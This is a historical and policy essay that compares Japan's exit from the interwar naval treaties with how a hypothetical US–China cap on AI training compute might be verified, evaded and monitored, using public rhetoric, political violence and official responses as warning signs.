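Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes three ways to verify limits on military AI: intrusive inspections, rules about physical features that outsiders can see, and restrictions on computing hardware. A cap on training compute would rely mainly on hardware restrictions and inspections.

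Inspectors would be looking for very large sites, because anyone who wants to break the cap quickly needs one. If an advanced chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take 10¹² chip-seconds, which is 116 days for 100,000 chips or about three years for 10,000. If each chip uses more than a kilowatt, a site with 100,000 of them draws over 100 megawatts, which requires power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

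Inspectors could then count the chips in a declared site and compare the number with purchase records and electricity use. It would be harder to find out what the chips had been doing. One method would be to make developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors could choose a stretch of training at random, have the developer repeat it, and see whether the result matched the saved copy.

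Governments will be less willing to admit inspectors who can see more. Lamberth and Scharre cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that the transparency needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit. Records detailed enough to prove how a company trained its model might also show a rival how to copy it.

Several kinds of evasion would be difficult to catch:

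- A government could spread a training run over smaller sites. Four undeclared sites with just under 10,000 chips each could reach the cap in about 290 days, if their operators could make them work together efficiently.
- A large declared site could legally run finished models for customers and switch to training in secret. With 400,000 chips it could pass the cap in 29 days, between two quarterly declarations.
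- Better training methods could produce a more capable model with the same number of operations, so the cap would become looser in practice without anyone breaking it.
- A developer could train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or steal a finished model, and use little compute of its own.
- Companies from other countries could train above the cap, because only two governments would have signed.

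Diplomats have often misjudged how a new technology would be used. Lamberth and Scharre note that before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only when projectiles released it. Germany's first large chlorine attack used canisters, which the wording allowed. A rule about computing operations used in training could leave a similar gap if developers find ways to improve a model that do not count as training.

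A government could also breach an AI agreement faster than a naval treaty. Warships took years to build, and a foreign attaché might notice the work at the shipyard. A government that already had a large data centre could exceed this cap within a month or two of deciding to. Most of the warning would have to come before the breach, from politics or from the construction of the data centre, which the agreement would permit.

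### The case against binding limits

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the May summit, uses the Washington treaty as its first example. In this account, the signatories planned their navies around the limits for years, until Japan withdrew in 1934 and began unrestricted building, so the treaty favoured the country willing to leave it.

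Its second example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. R Street expects both problems with AI, because compliant research would look the same as forbidden research and AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It also objects to the choice of negotiators, because it says Beijing sent diplomats without technical expertise to the earlier talks and the Treasury, which now leads for the Americans, should not be setting technical norms. R Street would prefer a crisis line and voluntary norms, which is close to what the two governments announced in September.

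The Washington treaty is a weaker example than R Street suggests. Japan stayed bound during its two years' notice, so the Americans and British had the same time to prepare, although they then accepted looser limits in a treaty without Japan. Years of designing ships to fit the limits may well have left them worse prepared. But the treaty should be judged against what would have happened without it. As Kato Tomosaburo had recognised, Japan would probably have lost an open race, so the treaty also held back the United States, the stronger industrial power.

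The biological weapons case is good evidence against limits that nobody checks, since that convention has no inspection system. It is weaker evidence against agreements with inspections, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, though Lamberth and Scharre point out that even this one has had violators. The case for limits on AI then depends on whether they can be checked. R Street argues, fairly, that counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would reveal little about its capability. But compute is a better counterpart to tonnage than parameters are, because it can be counted, and tonnage never had to measure fighting power exactly. The evasions listed above are still serious, and better training methods may be the worst of them because they require no cheating.

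R Street's deeper worry is that talks will drift into binding commitments. Lamberth and Scharre also find that arms control tends to build on earlier agreements, but they see this as making later agreements possible. They argue that a treaty's legal status has little effect on whether states comply, and that governments comply mostly because they fear rivals would respond to a violation in kind. If so, an agreement that let each side see the other's data centres could help even though either could leave, because a side that cheated would expect the other to find out and do the same.

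The United States and China may not want a cap at all, because both governments treat AI as extremely valuable. States resist giving up weapons of high military value, and arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially useful. If the two governments did sign a cap, it would probably be under pressure from the day it took effect, as the naval ratios were in Tokyo, so constant complaints about it would not show that either side was about to leave.

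## Public demands for a higher ratio, and public talk of an AI race

Public complaints are the easiest warning sign to see, because the people making them want an audience. But Japan kept to the Washington treaty through twelve years of argument over the ratios, and signed a second treaty during that time, so an observer could learn very little from the complaints alone. A change in Japan's demands would have been more informative.

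### From a larger share to no ratio

In November 1929 Japan made three demands, each for a set amount, and two of them were for 70 per cent of American tonnage. Naval officers called the demands the Three Principles and resisted any political compromise on them. But because the demands were for amounts, other governments could still grant part of them, and Reed and Matsudaira settled the dispute over heavy cruisers that way.

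By October 1934 Japan wanted to replace the ratios with a "global tonnage". When Admiral Yamamoto arrived in London, he told reporters that his government had a "cut and dried" plan for this, according to *Naval Parleys*, a press report of 17 October. Under the plan, all countries would have equal rights, and each would have enough ships to defend itself, however long its coastline or lines of communication. That last condition ruled out the usual British and American argument that a power with distant interests needs a larger fleet.

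The new demand was also much bigger. Together, the two treaties allowed the United States 1,186,200 tons of warships and Japan 763,050, or 64 per cent of the American total. Japan would have needed another 67,290 tons to reach 70 per cent overall. Equality would have meant closing a gap of 423,150 tons, with Japan building ships, the United States scrapping them, or both.

In a March 1935 interview with the Welsh journalist Gareth Jones, Navy Minister Osumi proposed setting the common upper limit as low as possible, then abolishing or drastically cutting the ships with the most offensive power (Jones, 1935). The Americans would need those ships to fight on Japan's side of the Pacific.

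### Whether equality was an opening bid

An opening bid is a demand that a negotiator expects to lower. If Japan's demand for equality was an opening bid, its officials would likely have hinted that they would accept less, reduced the demand when the Americans refused it, and dropped the threat to leave if they got a better offer.

They did hint that they would accept less. On 25 September 1934 Foreign Minister Hirota spoke to Edwin Neville, the American chargé d'affaires in Tokyo. Neville reported that day, in *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*, that Hirota wanted the Washington treaty to expire in 1936 but said Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to the British or American one. Hirota hoped that no power would increase its total tonnage after 1 January 1937, which would have left Japan with a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States.

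The delegates in London also discussed a projected agreement on new ships. According to the World War II Multimedia Database, a history website, Britain would have built six capital ships and Japan two, while Britain would have had 186,000 tons of new light cruisers, destroyers and submarines and Japan 180,000. Matsudaira and Yamamoto refused to take responsibility for the Japanese figures, so this was not a formal offer.

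But Japan did not lower its demand for equality. *Naval Talks in London* carries a Daily Mail report from 29 October that the Americans had refused the demand. In late November, the Japanese delegation denied rumours that Japan would settle for a ratio of 5:4:4, and rejected ratios of any kind. Osumi was still saying in March 1935 that Japan "must stand firm in our position". That July, a Navy Office spokesman said that Japan was not afraid of having no treaty, because it could then build a more effective defensive navy more cheaply, according to *Possible Failure of Naval Negotiations* (The Press, 1935). Japan walked out of the London conference six months later.

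Japan was probably willing to negotiate over how many ships it built, but not over formal equality or the end of the Washington treaty. Hirota took both positions in a single conversation. As foreign minister, he did not control the navy, so his assurance about the size of the future fleet was less reliable than one from Osumi, the navy minister, would have been.

The rejection of any ratio was therefore a better warning sign than the size of the demand. Japan had twice asked for 70 per cent and twice signed for less, but once its government objected to ratios altogether, a higher one could not satisfy it. This conclusion is tentative for two reasons. The American delegates opposed any change in the ratio, so nobody learned whether an offer of 70 per cent across the board would have divided the Japanese. Japan's rejection and exit are also a single case, which cannot show how often the sign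 is a false alarm.

The sign also came late. Yamamoto's interview gave 73 days' warning, and Hirota's private remarks gave 95. About a year before the interview, in October 1933, the naval officer Ishikawa Shingo had drafted a secret plan for Japan to denounce the treaty if Britain and the United States refused its demand.

### The navy's publicity campaign

The Japanese navy had been trying to shape public opinion for much longer. *Return to great power competition* (Mauch, 2022) traces its campaign from the Washington conference onwards. In the 1920s the treaty and fleet factions each argued their case through well-connected journalists and commentators. The navy lost control of the debate after the London conference of 1930 and the attack in Manchuria in 1931. From mid-1933 it tried to regain control by making its case directly, and the Navy Ministry's public relations office began publishing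 large numbers of booklets and pamphlets.

Mauch found the information in these publications remarkably complete and thought they accurately captured naval officers' views. About 18 months before the notice, a foreign attaché who read Japanese could have learned a great deal from them. But the pamphlets had other possible explanations. The Roosevelt administration decided in 1933 to build up to the treaty limits, which gave the Japanese navy a reason to campaign for more money even if it intended to stay in the treaties. The Japanese government had also begun to coordinate its news propaganda during the Manchurian crisis, so a busy ministry press office was not unusual.

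In 1934 the navy's public appeals turned to the treaties themselves. That spring TIME's *Keeper of Peace* quoted a naval appeal for public support that claimed the next naval conference "may decide the destiny of the Empire" and that Japan must use it to escape "unfavorable restrictions". By July, according to TIME's *Navies on the Mat*, naval officers were calling the issue "The 1935 Crisis". The Japanese slogan was a "crisis of 1935–36", referring to the conference due in 1935 and the end of the treaties in 1936. Japan's departure from the League of Nations was also due to take effect in March 1935.

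The campaign had supporters outside the navy. On 20 July 1934 the Imperial Bar Association called on the government to give notice of termination, in its *Statement on Washington Naval Treaty* (1934). The association had no power to give notice itself, but Japan did so five months later.

Ambassador Saito did speak for the government. The report in Papers Past dates his speech to the American Academy of Political and Social Science in Philadelphia to 24 November 1934, although a second dispatch in the same article, dated the 23rd, already refers to the announcement. Saito said that Japan would give notice "regardless" of what happened in London. He also answered the argument that the ratio already made Japan equal in its home waters. He said this argument assumed that the American fleet would fight in the western Pacific, but never that the Japanese fleet would fight in the eastern Pacific.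 He said the ratio was also a matter of prestige for Japan, and complained that foreigners saw the country as "a spoiled child who may run amok at any moment".

| Sign | Date | Lead time before the notice | Other explanation or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists argue the factions' cases over the ratios | From 1922 | Up to 12 years | The debate continued while Japan kept to both treaties |
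| Cabinet demands 70% | 26 November 1929 | 5 years, 1 month | Japan signed a treaty five months later |
| Navy Ministry begins its own pamphlets | Mid-1933 | About 18 months | Could be a campaign for a larger budget |
| Naval appeal against "restrictions" | Spring 1934 | About 8 months | Same |
| Officers speak of "The 1935 Crisis" | By July 1934 | About 5 months | The slogan named no specific action |
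| Lawyers call for notice | 20 July 1934 | 162 days | They did not speak for the government |
| Hirota wants the treaty to expire | 25 September 1934 | 95 days | Only diplomats heard it |
| Yamamoto announces a plan to replace ratios | 17 October 1934 | 73 days | Could have been an opening bid |
| Saito says Japan will give notice | 24 November 1934 | 35 days | None likely |

The strongest signs came last. Saito's speech left little doubt that Japan would leave the treaties, but a government that first took Japan seriously in late November had only five weeks to respond.

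### How publicity makes compromise harder

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage leaders suffer at home when they back down in public. Hamaguchi could accept 60 per cent in heavy cruisers in 1930 partly because much of the public supported the treaty. A cabinet that accepted another ratio in 1934 would have had to defend it to people who had spent a year reading the Navy Ministry's case against the limits. Prestige made this harder still, because it is more difficult to compromise on equality than on tonnage.

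There is reason to take a publicity campaign more seriously than private complaints, since the campaign leaves the government less room to compromise. But a government may also stir up its public to get a better deal, because its negotiators can then say that opinion at home will not let them accept less. A campaign could therefore also come before a successful agreement.

Some Americans thought that Japanese opinion could still change. A 1935 report to the U.S. State Department recommended building up to full treaty strength and making it obvious that the United States would preserve the ratio at any cost. It predicted that this would help more moderate admirals, including Nomura and Nagano, show younger officers that parity was hopeless. If that was right, the navy's campaign had made compromise difficult but not impossible.

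A more basic objection is that angry talk takes little effort and governments produce a lot of it. China's warnings to the United States are a good modern example. Roach's paper *China's Red Line Inflation Problem* argues that President Xi has become too fond of "red lines", and lists four that he gave President Biden in 2022: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. *China's Rage Machine*, Yu's commentary for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, goes further and treats Beijing's outrage as a sign of weakness. Beijing's most strident warnings concern the Taiwan Strait, and it has issued them habitually for decades.

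I would not discard public statements for this reason, but I would give a statement more weight if the speaker can commit the government, if it names a specific action, and if it breaks with what the same government said before. Saito's speech met all three conditions. The lawyers' call named an action, but the lawyers had no authority to commit the government, and "The 1935 Crisis" named no action.

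### Race talk in Washington and Beijing

American officials talk openly about an AI race with China. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Both parties use similar language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators at a May 2025 hearing, the Republican Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and the Democrat Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China"). *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports similar worries from Senator Jim Banks and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

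Much of this language came from companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology firms then used the race to argue against regulation and for military contracts. OpenAI's submission to the 2025 plan mentioned China more than 30 times. The companies resemble the journalists who spoke for Japan's naval factions in the 1920s, but they have commercial interests of their own, so a count of American race talk partly measures lobbying.

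Chinese officials rarely describe AI development as a race. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, mentions neither artificial general intelligence nor superintelligence, although the five-year plan released in March 2026 promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise finds that China does not obviously talk in public as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence, but warns that American race talk may push it to do so. A paper from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the race narrative "deeply misleading".

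Chinese complaints are more often about being held back. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative*, a March 2025 article in the state newspaper Global Times, compared American policy to the Cold War embargo on technology for the socialist bloc. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". CNA reported that the commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" with the American chip controls of November.

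The Chinese complaint is closer to Japan's in 1934, because a weaker power is objecting to limits that a stronger one imposes. American talk of dominance is closer to the position of the American delegates, who refused to accept equality. Neither comparison shows that an AI agreement would fail. According to a Just Security analysis, the two governments' 2025 plans used opposing language but promoted similar policies: faster adoption at home, support for exports and open-source AI, and managing risks without constraining development.

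### What researchers have measured

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition* (2026), a preprint, is the largest count of this rhetoric. It used a language model to classify how the two countries described each other in more than 100,000 American and Chinese documents from 2001 to 2025. American discourse became adversarial in March 2018 and stayed that way, and Chinese discourse followed in May 2019. Earlier confrontational American statements predicted a harder Chinese stance, but China's nationalist, capability and interest narratives about itself did not.

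General hostility between the two governments cannot serve as a warning that an AI agreement is about to end, because both were already hostile when they made all of their AI commitments, from the 2024 nuclear statement to the 2026 incident channel.

Hostile language can also increase while cooperative language remains common. *MDAF* (2026) describes a system for automatically coding the China policies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. After 2017, officials increasingly described economic issues in terms of threat and vulnerability, yet signals of cooperation on trade stayed surprisingly high. A monitor who counted only hostile language would have missed those signals.

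The choice of texts also affects the findings. *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025), an article by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, reports on research in the journal *International Security* that used over 12,000 Chinese articles and leaders' speeches and concluded that China's aims were limited and consistent. CGTN had an obvious reason to publicise that conclusion. *Beyond the AI Cold War*, from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, describes an analysis of 200 AI policy documents that found common ground between American states and Chinese provinces. Those governments, however, would not decide whether to leave an AI agreement.

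### The change in wording that would matter under a compute cap

Complaints would be routine under the hypothetical cap of 10²⁷ operations, so it is useful to distinguish disputes over the terms from rejection of the principle that the same cap binds both countries.

| What an official asks for | Japanese example | Example under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A different number | 70% of the American fleet, 1929 | Raise the cap to 10²⁸ operations |
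| An exception to the rules | Early replacement of submarines, 1930 | Stop counting later training of the same model |
| Something in return | A halt to new Pacific bases, 1922 | Loosen controls on chip exports |
| A different principle, or no limit | No ratios, 1934 | The cap must preserve America's lead, or no cap may restrict China's right to development |

The warning sign would be movement from the first three rows to the last. The phrases alone are not a useful sign, because American officials already talk about leadership and Xi already talks about the right to development. It would be new for an official to use them to argue against the cap.

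A monitor would collect every official statement about the cap and count how many fit each row, with a further group for statements that support the cap. It should also record who spoke, because a statement from a minister who can recommend withdrawal matters more than one from a member of Congress, who cannot order it. The monitor should compare each government's count only with that government's earlier counts, because Americans argue about AI in public far more than Chinese officials do.

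Suppose a government averages two statements a quarter that reject the principle. If the statements are independent, four or more would occur by chance in about one in seven quarters, so four is little cause for concern. Eight or more would occur by chance in about one in 900 quarters. In practice, officials repeat each other's lines, so the monitor should count separate decisions to speak, not the number of newspapers that print the same sentence.

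Software can help find the statements. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) describes a classifier that compares pairs of Chinese policy documents and detects whether the later one broadens, narrows or reverses the earlier one. In AI policy under Xi, it found 1,147 broadenings, 86 narrowings and 18 reversals. Changes of direction appeared in 9.7 per cent of national pairs but 1.6 per cent of provincial ones, so a monitor should concentrate on the central government's documents. A rare event such as a reversal could be a valuable sign if the software identifies it reliably. The researchers checked ten results on newer documents and found eight correct, but that sample is too small to establish reliability, and people could easily read all 18 reversals themselves.

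### What translation and censorship do to the count

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appeared near "safety" in American official AI texts and near *anquan* in Chinese ones from 2023 to 2025, using a score that is higher when two words occur together more often than chance would predict. The closest associations were robustness (0.383) and reliability (0.342) in the American documents, and stability (0.242) and testing (0.226) in the Chinese ones. Always translating *anquan* as "safety" would make some statements about social order read as statements about faulty models.

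The usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence causes a similar problem, because a more direct translation is "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds much less like the finish line of a race. People who read the original language should therefore do the sorting before anyone translates the text.

Official wording can change without a change in policy. On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in correspondence and other non-statutory documents, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. A simple keyword count would show a sudden rise in American mentions of superintelligence that autumn. Officials may also let AI draft their texts, which could change their wording for no political reason. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) estimates how much official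 American and Chinese writing comes from AI, and a monitor could use such estimates to check whether a shift in wording coincided with a change in how much officials used AI to draft.

Censorship is harder to correct for. Chinese officials can suppress complaints about an agreement until they have decided to leave it, so the count would stay flat and then jump too late to give much warning. They can also order a hundred newspapers to print the same complaint, making one instruction look like a wave of opinion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so scholars must infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions to rules.

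Government control of publishing can make a change in public statements more informative. Foreign readers learned more about the Navy Ministry's intentions from its pamphlets than from a newspaper argument between factions, because the ministry had chosen to publish the pamphlets. Similarly, new wording about the cap in a Chinese leader's speech would probably reflect a decision by the leadership. A monitor would need to save each text on the day it appears, because a censor can edit the online version later.

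## Violence against the people who made the treaty

By 1932, governing Japan in a way that nationalists disliked was dangerous as well as unpopular. In eighteen months, gunmen shot two prime ministers, a former finance minister and the head of the Mitsui business group, and all four died. The naval treaties were probably the main grievance in only one of these attacks, and Inukai, the last victim, had opposed the London treaty himself. The attacks were therefore a less obvious warning that Japan would leave the treaties than they appear.

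### The shooting of Hamaguchi, November 1930

Sagoya Tomeo, a 20-year-old with two convictions for assault, shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi at Tokyo station on 14 November 1930, six weeks after Japan ratified the London treaty. According to the National Diet Library's *Shooting of Prime Minister HAMAGUCHI Osachi*, Sagoya was enraged that the cabinet had allegedly usurped the Emperor's right of supreme command. *Pure Spirits* (Orbach 2018), a study of how Japanese courts treated right-wing assassins, gives the same motive and cites the court's verdict.

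However, the Hawera Star's *ATTEMPTED ASSASSINATION* (1931) reports that Sagoya told his examiners killing Hamaguchi would restore Japan's prosperity. He may have been angry about both the treaty and the economy, since Hamaguchi was cutting spending during a depression. The verdict is better evidence than this short wireless report, so the treaty was probably the main motive.

The shooting did not weaken the treaty in the short run. The opposition Seiyukai party refused to debate the budget until the wounded prime minister appeared in the Diet, and he resigned in April 1931. Wakatsuki, who had led the Japanese delegation in London, succeeded him.

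### The League of Blood, early 1932

The next killers belonged to a group led by the priest Inoue Nissho, which prosecutors named the League of Blood. They shot the former finance minister Inoue Junnosuke on 9 February 1932 and Dan Takuma, the director-general of Mitsui, on 5 March. *Nationalist Extremism in Early Showa Japan* (2001) reports that they at one point planned to kill twenty political and financial leaders.

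Their complaint was mostly about money and class, and the treaty was at most a minor motive. Inoue Nissho recruited young peasants, who swore to kill leaders they thought had betrayed Japan or exploited its farmers, according to HistoryNet. Inoue Junnosuke had served in the cabinet that accepted the London treaty, but Dan was a businessman who had no part in it.

### The killing of Inukai, 15 May 1932

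Naval officers, helped by army cadets and civilians, shot Prime Minister Inukai on 15 May 1932. Contemporary reports give different motives. TIME's *Japan* reported that the killers feared his war policy was not firm enough, and *ASSASSINATION OF MR INUKAI*, a press report of February 1934, blamed the army and navy's impatience over Manchuria. The defendants spoke at their trials of a corrupt political system, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *JAPANESE OUTRAGES* (1933). TIME's *JAPAN*, a report on the naval verdict, added that they were protesting against the "shameful naval ratio" of 5:5:3, which they thought should be 5:5:5.

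These men resented the ratio, but that does not explain why they killed Inukai, who had also opposed the London treaty. They wanted to end party government and bring the Emperor into more direct control, and Inukai was the party politician in office. It would be wrong to count his death as an attack on a supporter of the treaty.

The defendants' demand for a 5:5:5 naval ratio may have been a more useful warning than the murder. They made it publicly almost a year before Yamamoto took a plan for equality to London. However, they had no authority to speak for the government. The navy had also begun its own publicity campaign that summer, so they may have emphasised the ratio because it was already popular.

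### The plots of 1934

In November 1934, the authorities uncovered a plot by army officers and cadets to kill senior statesmen. Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, named the court official Count Makino among the targets but said he could not confirm the rumours. His 1936 despatch instead listed Saionji, who had backed the London treaty, and the president of the Seiyukai, a party that had opposed it. The plotters wanted a "renovation of the country", and there is little sign that naval limits mattered to them. The authorities uncovered the plot only about five weeks before Japan gave notice.

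The London treaty did come up early in 1936, when an army officer on trial for murdering a general accused Saito Makoto, a treaty-faction admiral and former prime minister, of helping to bring Japan into it. Rebel soldiers killed Saito that February. By then Japan had already given notice and walked out of the London conference, so this evidence came too late to serve as a warning.

### The trials

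The naval court sentenced two officers to 15 years in prison for their part in Inukai's murder and eight other defendants to shorter terms, according to the Waikato Times' *MURDERERS PUNISHED* (1933). The prosecutor, Yamamoto Koji, had asked for executions and life imprisonment. He argued that a pure motive could not excuse a crime, least of all one committed by servicemen. The public reaction was so hostile that he had to resign from the navy.

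Army Minister Araki had already sided with the defendants in public, describing them as pure and naive men who had acted selflessly for the country. Navy Minister Osumi spoke in similar terms at about the time he was retiring admirals who had defended the treaties. The services charged their own men with rebellion, and civilian prosecutors charged the civilians with murder. The civilian court was stricter and gave life sentences, but Orbach found that its presiding judge privately sympathised with the defendants' ideals and timed the verdict so they could benefit from an imperial amnesty.

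In the League of Blood trial, Judge Sakamaki first ordered the defendants to keep to the facts. Their lawyers accused the court of "anti-Japanese views" and tried to have the judges removed. Sakamaki visited Inoue Nissho in jail to ask his advice, and resigned a few months later. His successor let the defendants talk about their motives at length. When he sentenced the killers in November 1934, he spared their lives and said he hoped an amnesty would soon free them.

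Sagoya had no powerful institution behind him. Days before the naval verdict, the Supreme Court upheld his death sentence, although it accepted that his motives were pure. An amnesty soon reduced even his sentence to life imprisonment, and he left prison in 1940.

Orbach traces this leniency to "subjectivism", his term for the belief that a crime should be judged largely by the offender's state of mind. The belief drew on the legend of the *shishi*, the samurai activists who had attacked foreigners and officials in the Emperor's name in the 1860s, many of whom later ran the country. A newer school of criminal law, which emphasised rehabilitation, gave judges another reason to consider motives, though neither idea had anything to do with naval limits.

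### Was tolerance a better sign than violence?

Political murder by itself was an unreliable warning sign. A railway worker stabbed Prime Minister Hara Takashi to death on 4 November 1921, eight days before the Washington conference opened. Japan signed the treaty three months later and kept to it for more than a decade.

Tolerance of murder also gave a false alarm in 1923, eleven years before Japan left the treaties. That September, a month after the Washington treaty took effect, the army captain Amakasu Masahiko and his men murdered two anarchists and a six-year-old boy. A court-martial sentenced Amakasu to ten years in prison, but 650,000 people signed petitions for his release, and he served less than three years.

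By 1933, however, tolerance of such violence had spread. Civilian judges had refused to treat patriotism as a mitigating factor in Hara's case, but the League of Blood's lawyers drove a judge off the bench for trying to do the same. The navy was now excusing officers of its own who hated the ratios. This was more relevant than the army's leniency towards Amakasu because any new naval treaty would have needed the navy's cooperation. A senior naval source told the Japanese news agency Rengo that a single death sentence would have caused unrest among officers. If the navy's leaders believed that, they had reason to expect similar trouble over another unequal ratio.

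The naval verdict came nearly 14 months before the notice, and foreign newspapers reported it at once. I would rank it above any of the murders as a warning, but it is fairly weak evidence. It showed that the navy could not or would not control its radical officers, which made compromise harder, but a navy that punished them more harshly could also have left the treaty. In 1936, after soldiers killed several leaders in an attempted coup, Emperor Hirohito intervened and the courts had the ringleaders executed, but Japan did not return to the treaties.

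### How fear could have changed policy

An assassination can affect policy by changing what other officials do. A minister who thinks naval limits are cheaper than an arms race may stop saying so, first in public and then in cabinet. His colleagues then underestimate the support for a treaty, and undecided officials have more reason to side with the navy. Lenient sentences make this worse because they do less to deter further attacks and show officials that the state may not protect them.

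There is some evidence of this in Japan. TIME reported that no prominent Japanese dared be quoted on the naval verdict, and that one senior civilian would say only anonymously that he was "struck dumb". That month, a student looking for Admiral Takarabe, who had negotiated the London treaty, read a protest to the admiral's secretary and then cut open his own abdomen. The naval court let Inukai's killers speak freely because its presiding officer wanted to avoid Sakamaki's fate. In December 1934 Grew described liberal opinion as "inarticulate and largely impotent", and thought that some officials courted the military to protect their careers.

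This evidence shows that people were frightened, or at least careful, but not that fear changed anyone's position on the naval treaty. Wakatsuki became prime minister after Hamaguchi was shot, and the treaty-faction admirals Saito and Okada led the next two governments after Inukai's death. Their willingness to take such a dangerous job is evidence against a simple story of intimidation. Okada's government still gave notice of withdrawal, but he could have had reasons other than fear.

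Another explanation is that the murders mattered mainly because they changed who governed. For more than a decade before 1932, Japan's elder statesmen had usually chosen the leader of the largest party in the lower house as prime minister. After Inukai's death, no party member held the office until 1945, as Fouraker notes in *Saitō Takao and Parliamentary Politics in 1930s Japan*. The navy had faced a prime minister with a party majority behind him in 1930, but it no longer did.

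The American naval buildup and the 1934 deadline for notice would have put pressure on the treaties even if nobody had been shot. The violence probably made it easier for the navy to get its way, but I doubt it was the main reason Japan left. Historians would have a stronger case for intimidation as a cause if they found an official who defended the ratios in private, then abandoned them in cabinet after a threat.

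### Attacks on people in AI

The best-documented recent attack on someone in AI was on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's San Francisco home. Security guards put out the fire and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's offices, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building.

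The alleged motive was fear of AI. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes essays in which Moreno-Gama warned that AI could cause human extinction. Prosecutors say he carried a plan to kill Altman and a list of other AI leaders, according to Israel National News' *Assassination attempt targets Jewish OpenAI CEO*. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that in June police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have been an accomplice. The following month a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

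Two days after the fire, someone in a passing car appeared to fire a shot at the same house. Thubron's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* reports that police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm but had not established a link to the first attack.

We can learn little from either incident about an agreement between the United States and China. Altman does not negotiate for either government, and Moreno-Gama allegedly attacked him out of a belief that companies were building AI too fast. Sagoya, by contrast, shot a prime minister for accepting naval limits. A closer parallel would be an attack on an American or Chinese official for agreeing to a cap on compute, or on an inspector who came to check a data centre.

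A count of attacks would be a poor measure of danger even if the targets were the right ones. Suppose there is one attack a year on average, and the danger then doubles. If attacks are independent, the chance of two or more in a year rises from 26 to 59 per cent, so seeing that many would be only weak evidence that the danger had doubled. The count also depends on what qualifies as an attack. April 2026 had either one or two attacks on Altman, depending on what the people in the car intended.

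### What to track instead

The official response to an attack is easier to interpret than the number of attacks, because it comes from people with authority and a monitor can compare it with how the same government treats similar crimes without a political motive.

| What to record | Japan, after Inukai's murder | United States, after the attack of 10 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First official statements | Army and navy ministers expressed sympathy for the killers | The FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and particularly serious" |
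| Charges | Rebellion for servicemen, murder for civilians | Attempted murder and arson, with federal weapons and explosives charges |
| Response of people who shared the grievance | Many newspapers printed the killers' statements sympathetically | PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, condemned the attack |
| Result | At most 15 years for the naval officers; their prosecutor lost his career | Case still before the courts in July 2026 |

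The American response so far looks nothing like Japan's in 1933. A monitor would still need to follow the case beyond the verdict, since Sagoya's death sentence looked severe until the amnesty. It would also need to record pardons, early releases and the careers of judges and prosecutors.

Tracking how many officials defend an AI agreement under their own names would also be useful. If named support fell after a threat while anonymous support continued, that would be better evidence of intimidation than the threat itself. Officials in Washington often speak anonymously for ordinary reasons, so monitors should look for changes from each official's usual practice. This would work less well in China, where officials rarely disagree with policy in public and the government could keep both an attack and any trial secret.

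## Removing the treaty's supporters from office

Osumi Mineo, Japan's navy minister, could end an officer's career by putting him on the reserve list. Between March 1933 and December 1934 he did this to six admirals who had worked on the London treaty, knew the United States well or defended the Navy Ministry's authority. Over the same period the Naval General Staff gained powers it had lacked in 1930.

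A monitor should treat replacing officials differently from changing who has the authority to decide. A later minister can appoint different people, but a change in authority remains after the officials who made it have left.

### The quarrel over supreme command, 1930

Japan's constitution gave the Emperor supreme command of the army and navy and, in a separate article, the power to fix their size. He used both powers on advice. The General Staff advised him on operations and the cabinet on most other matters. The size of the fleet affected both war plans and the budget, but the constitution did not specify who should advise him on it.

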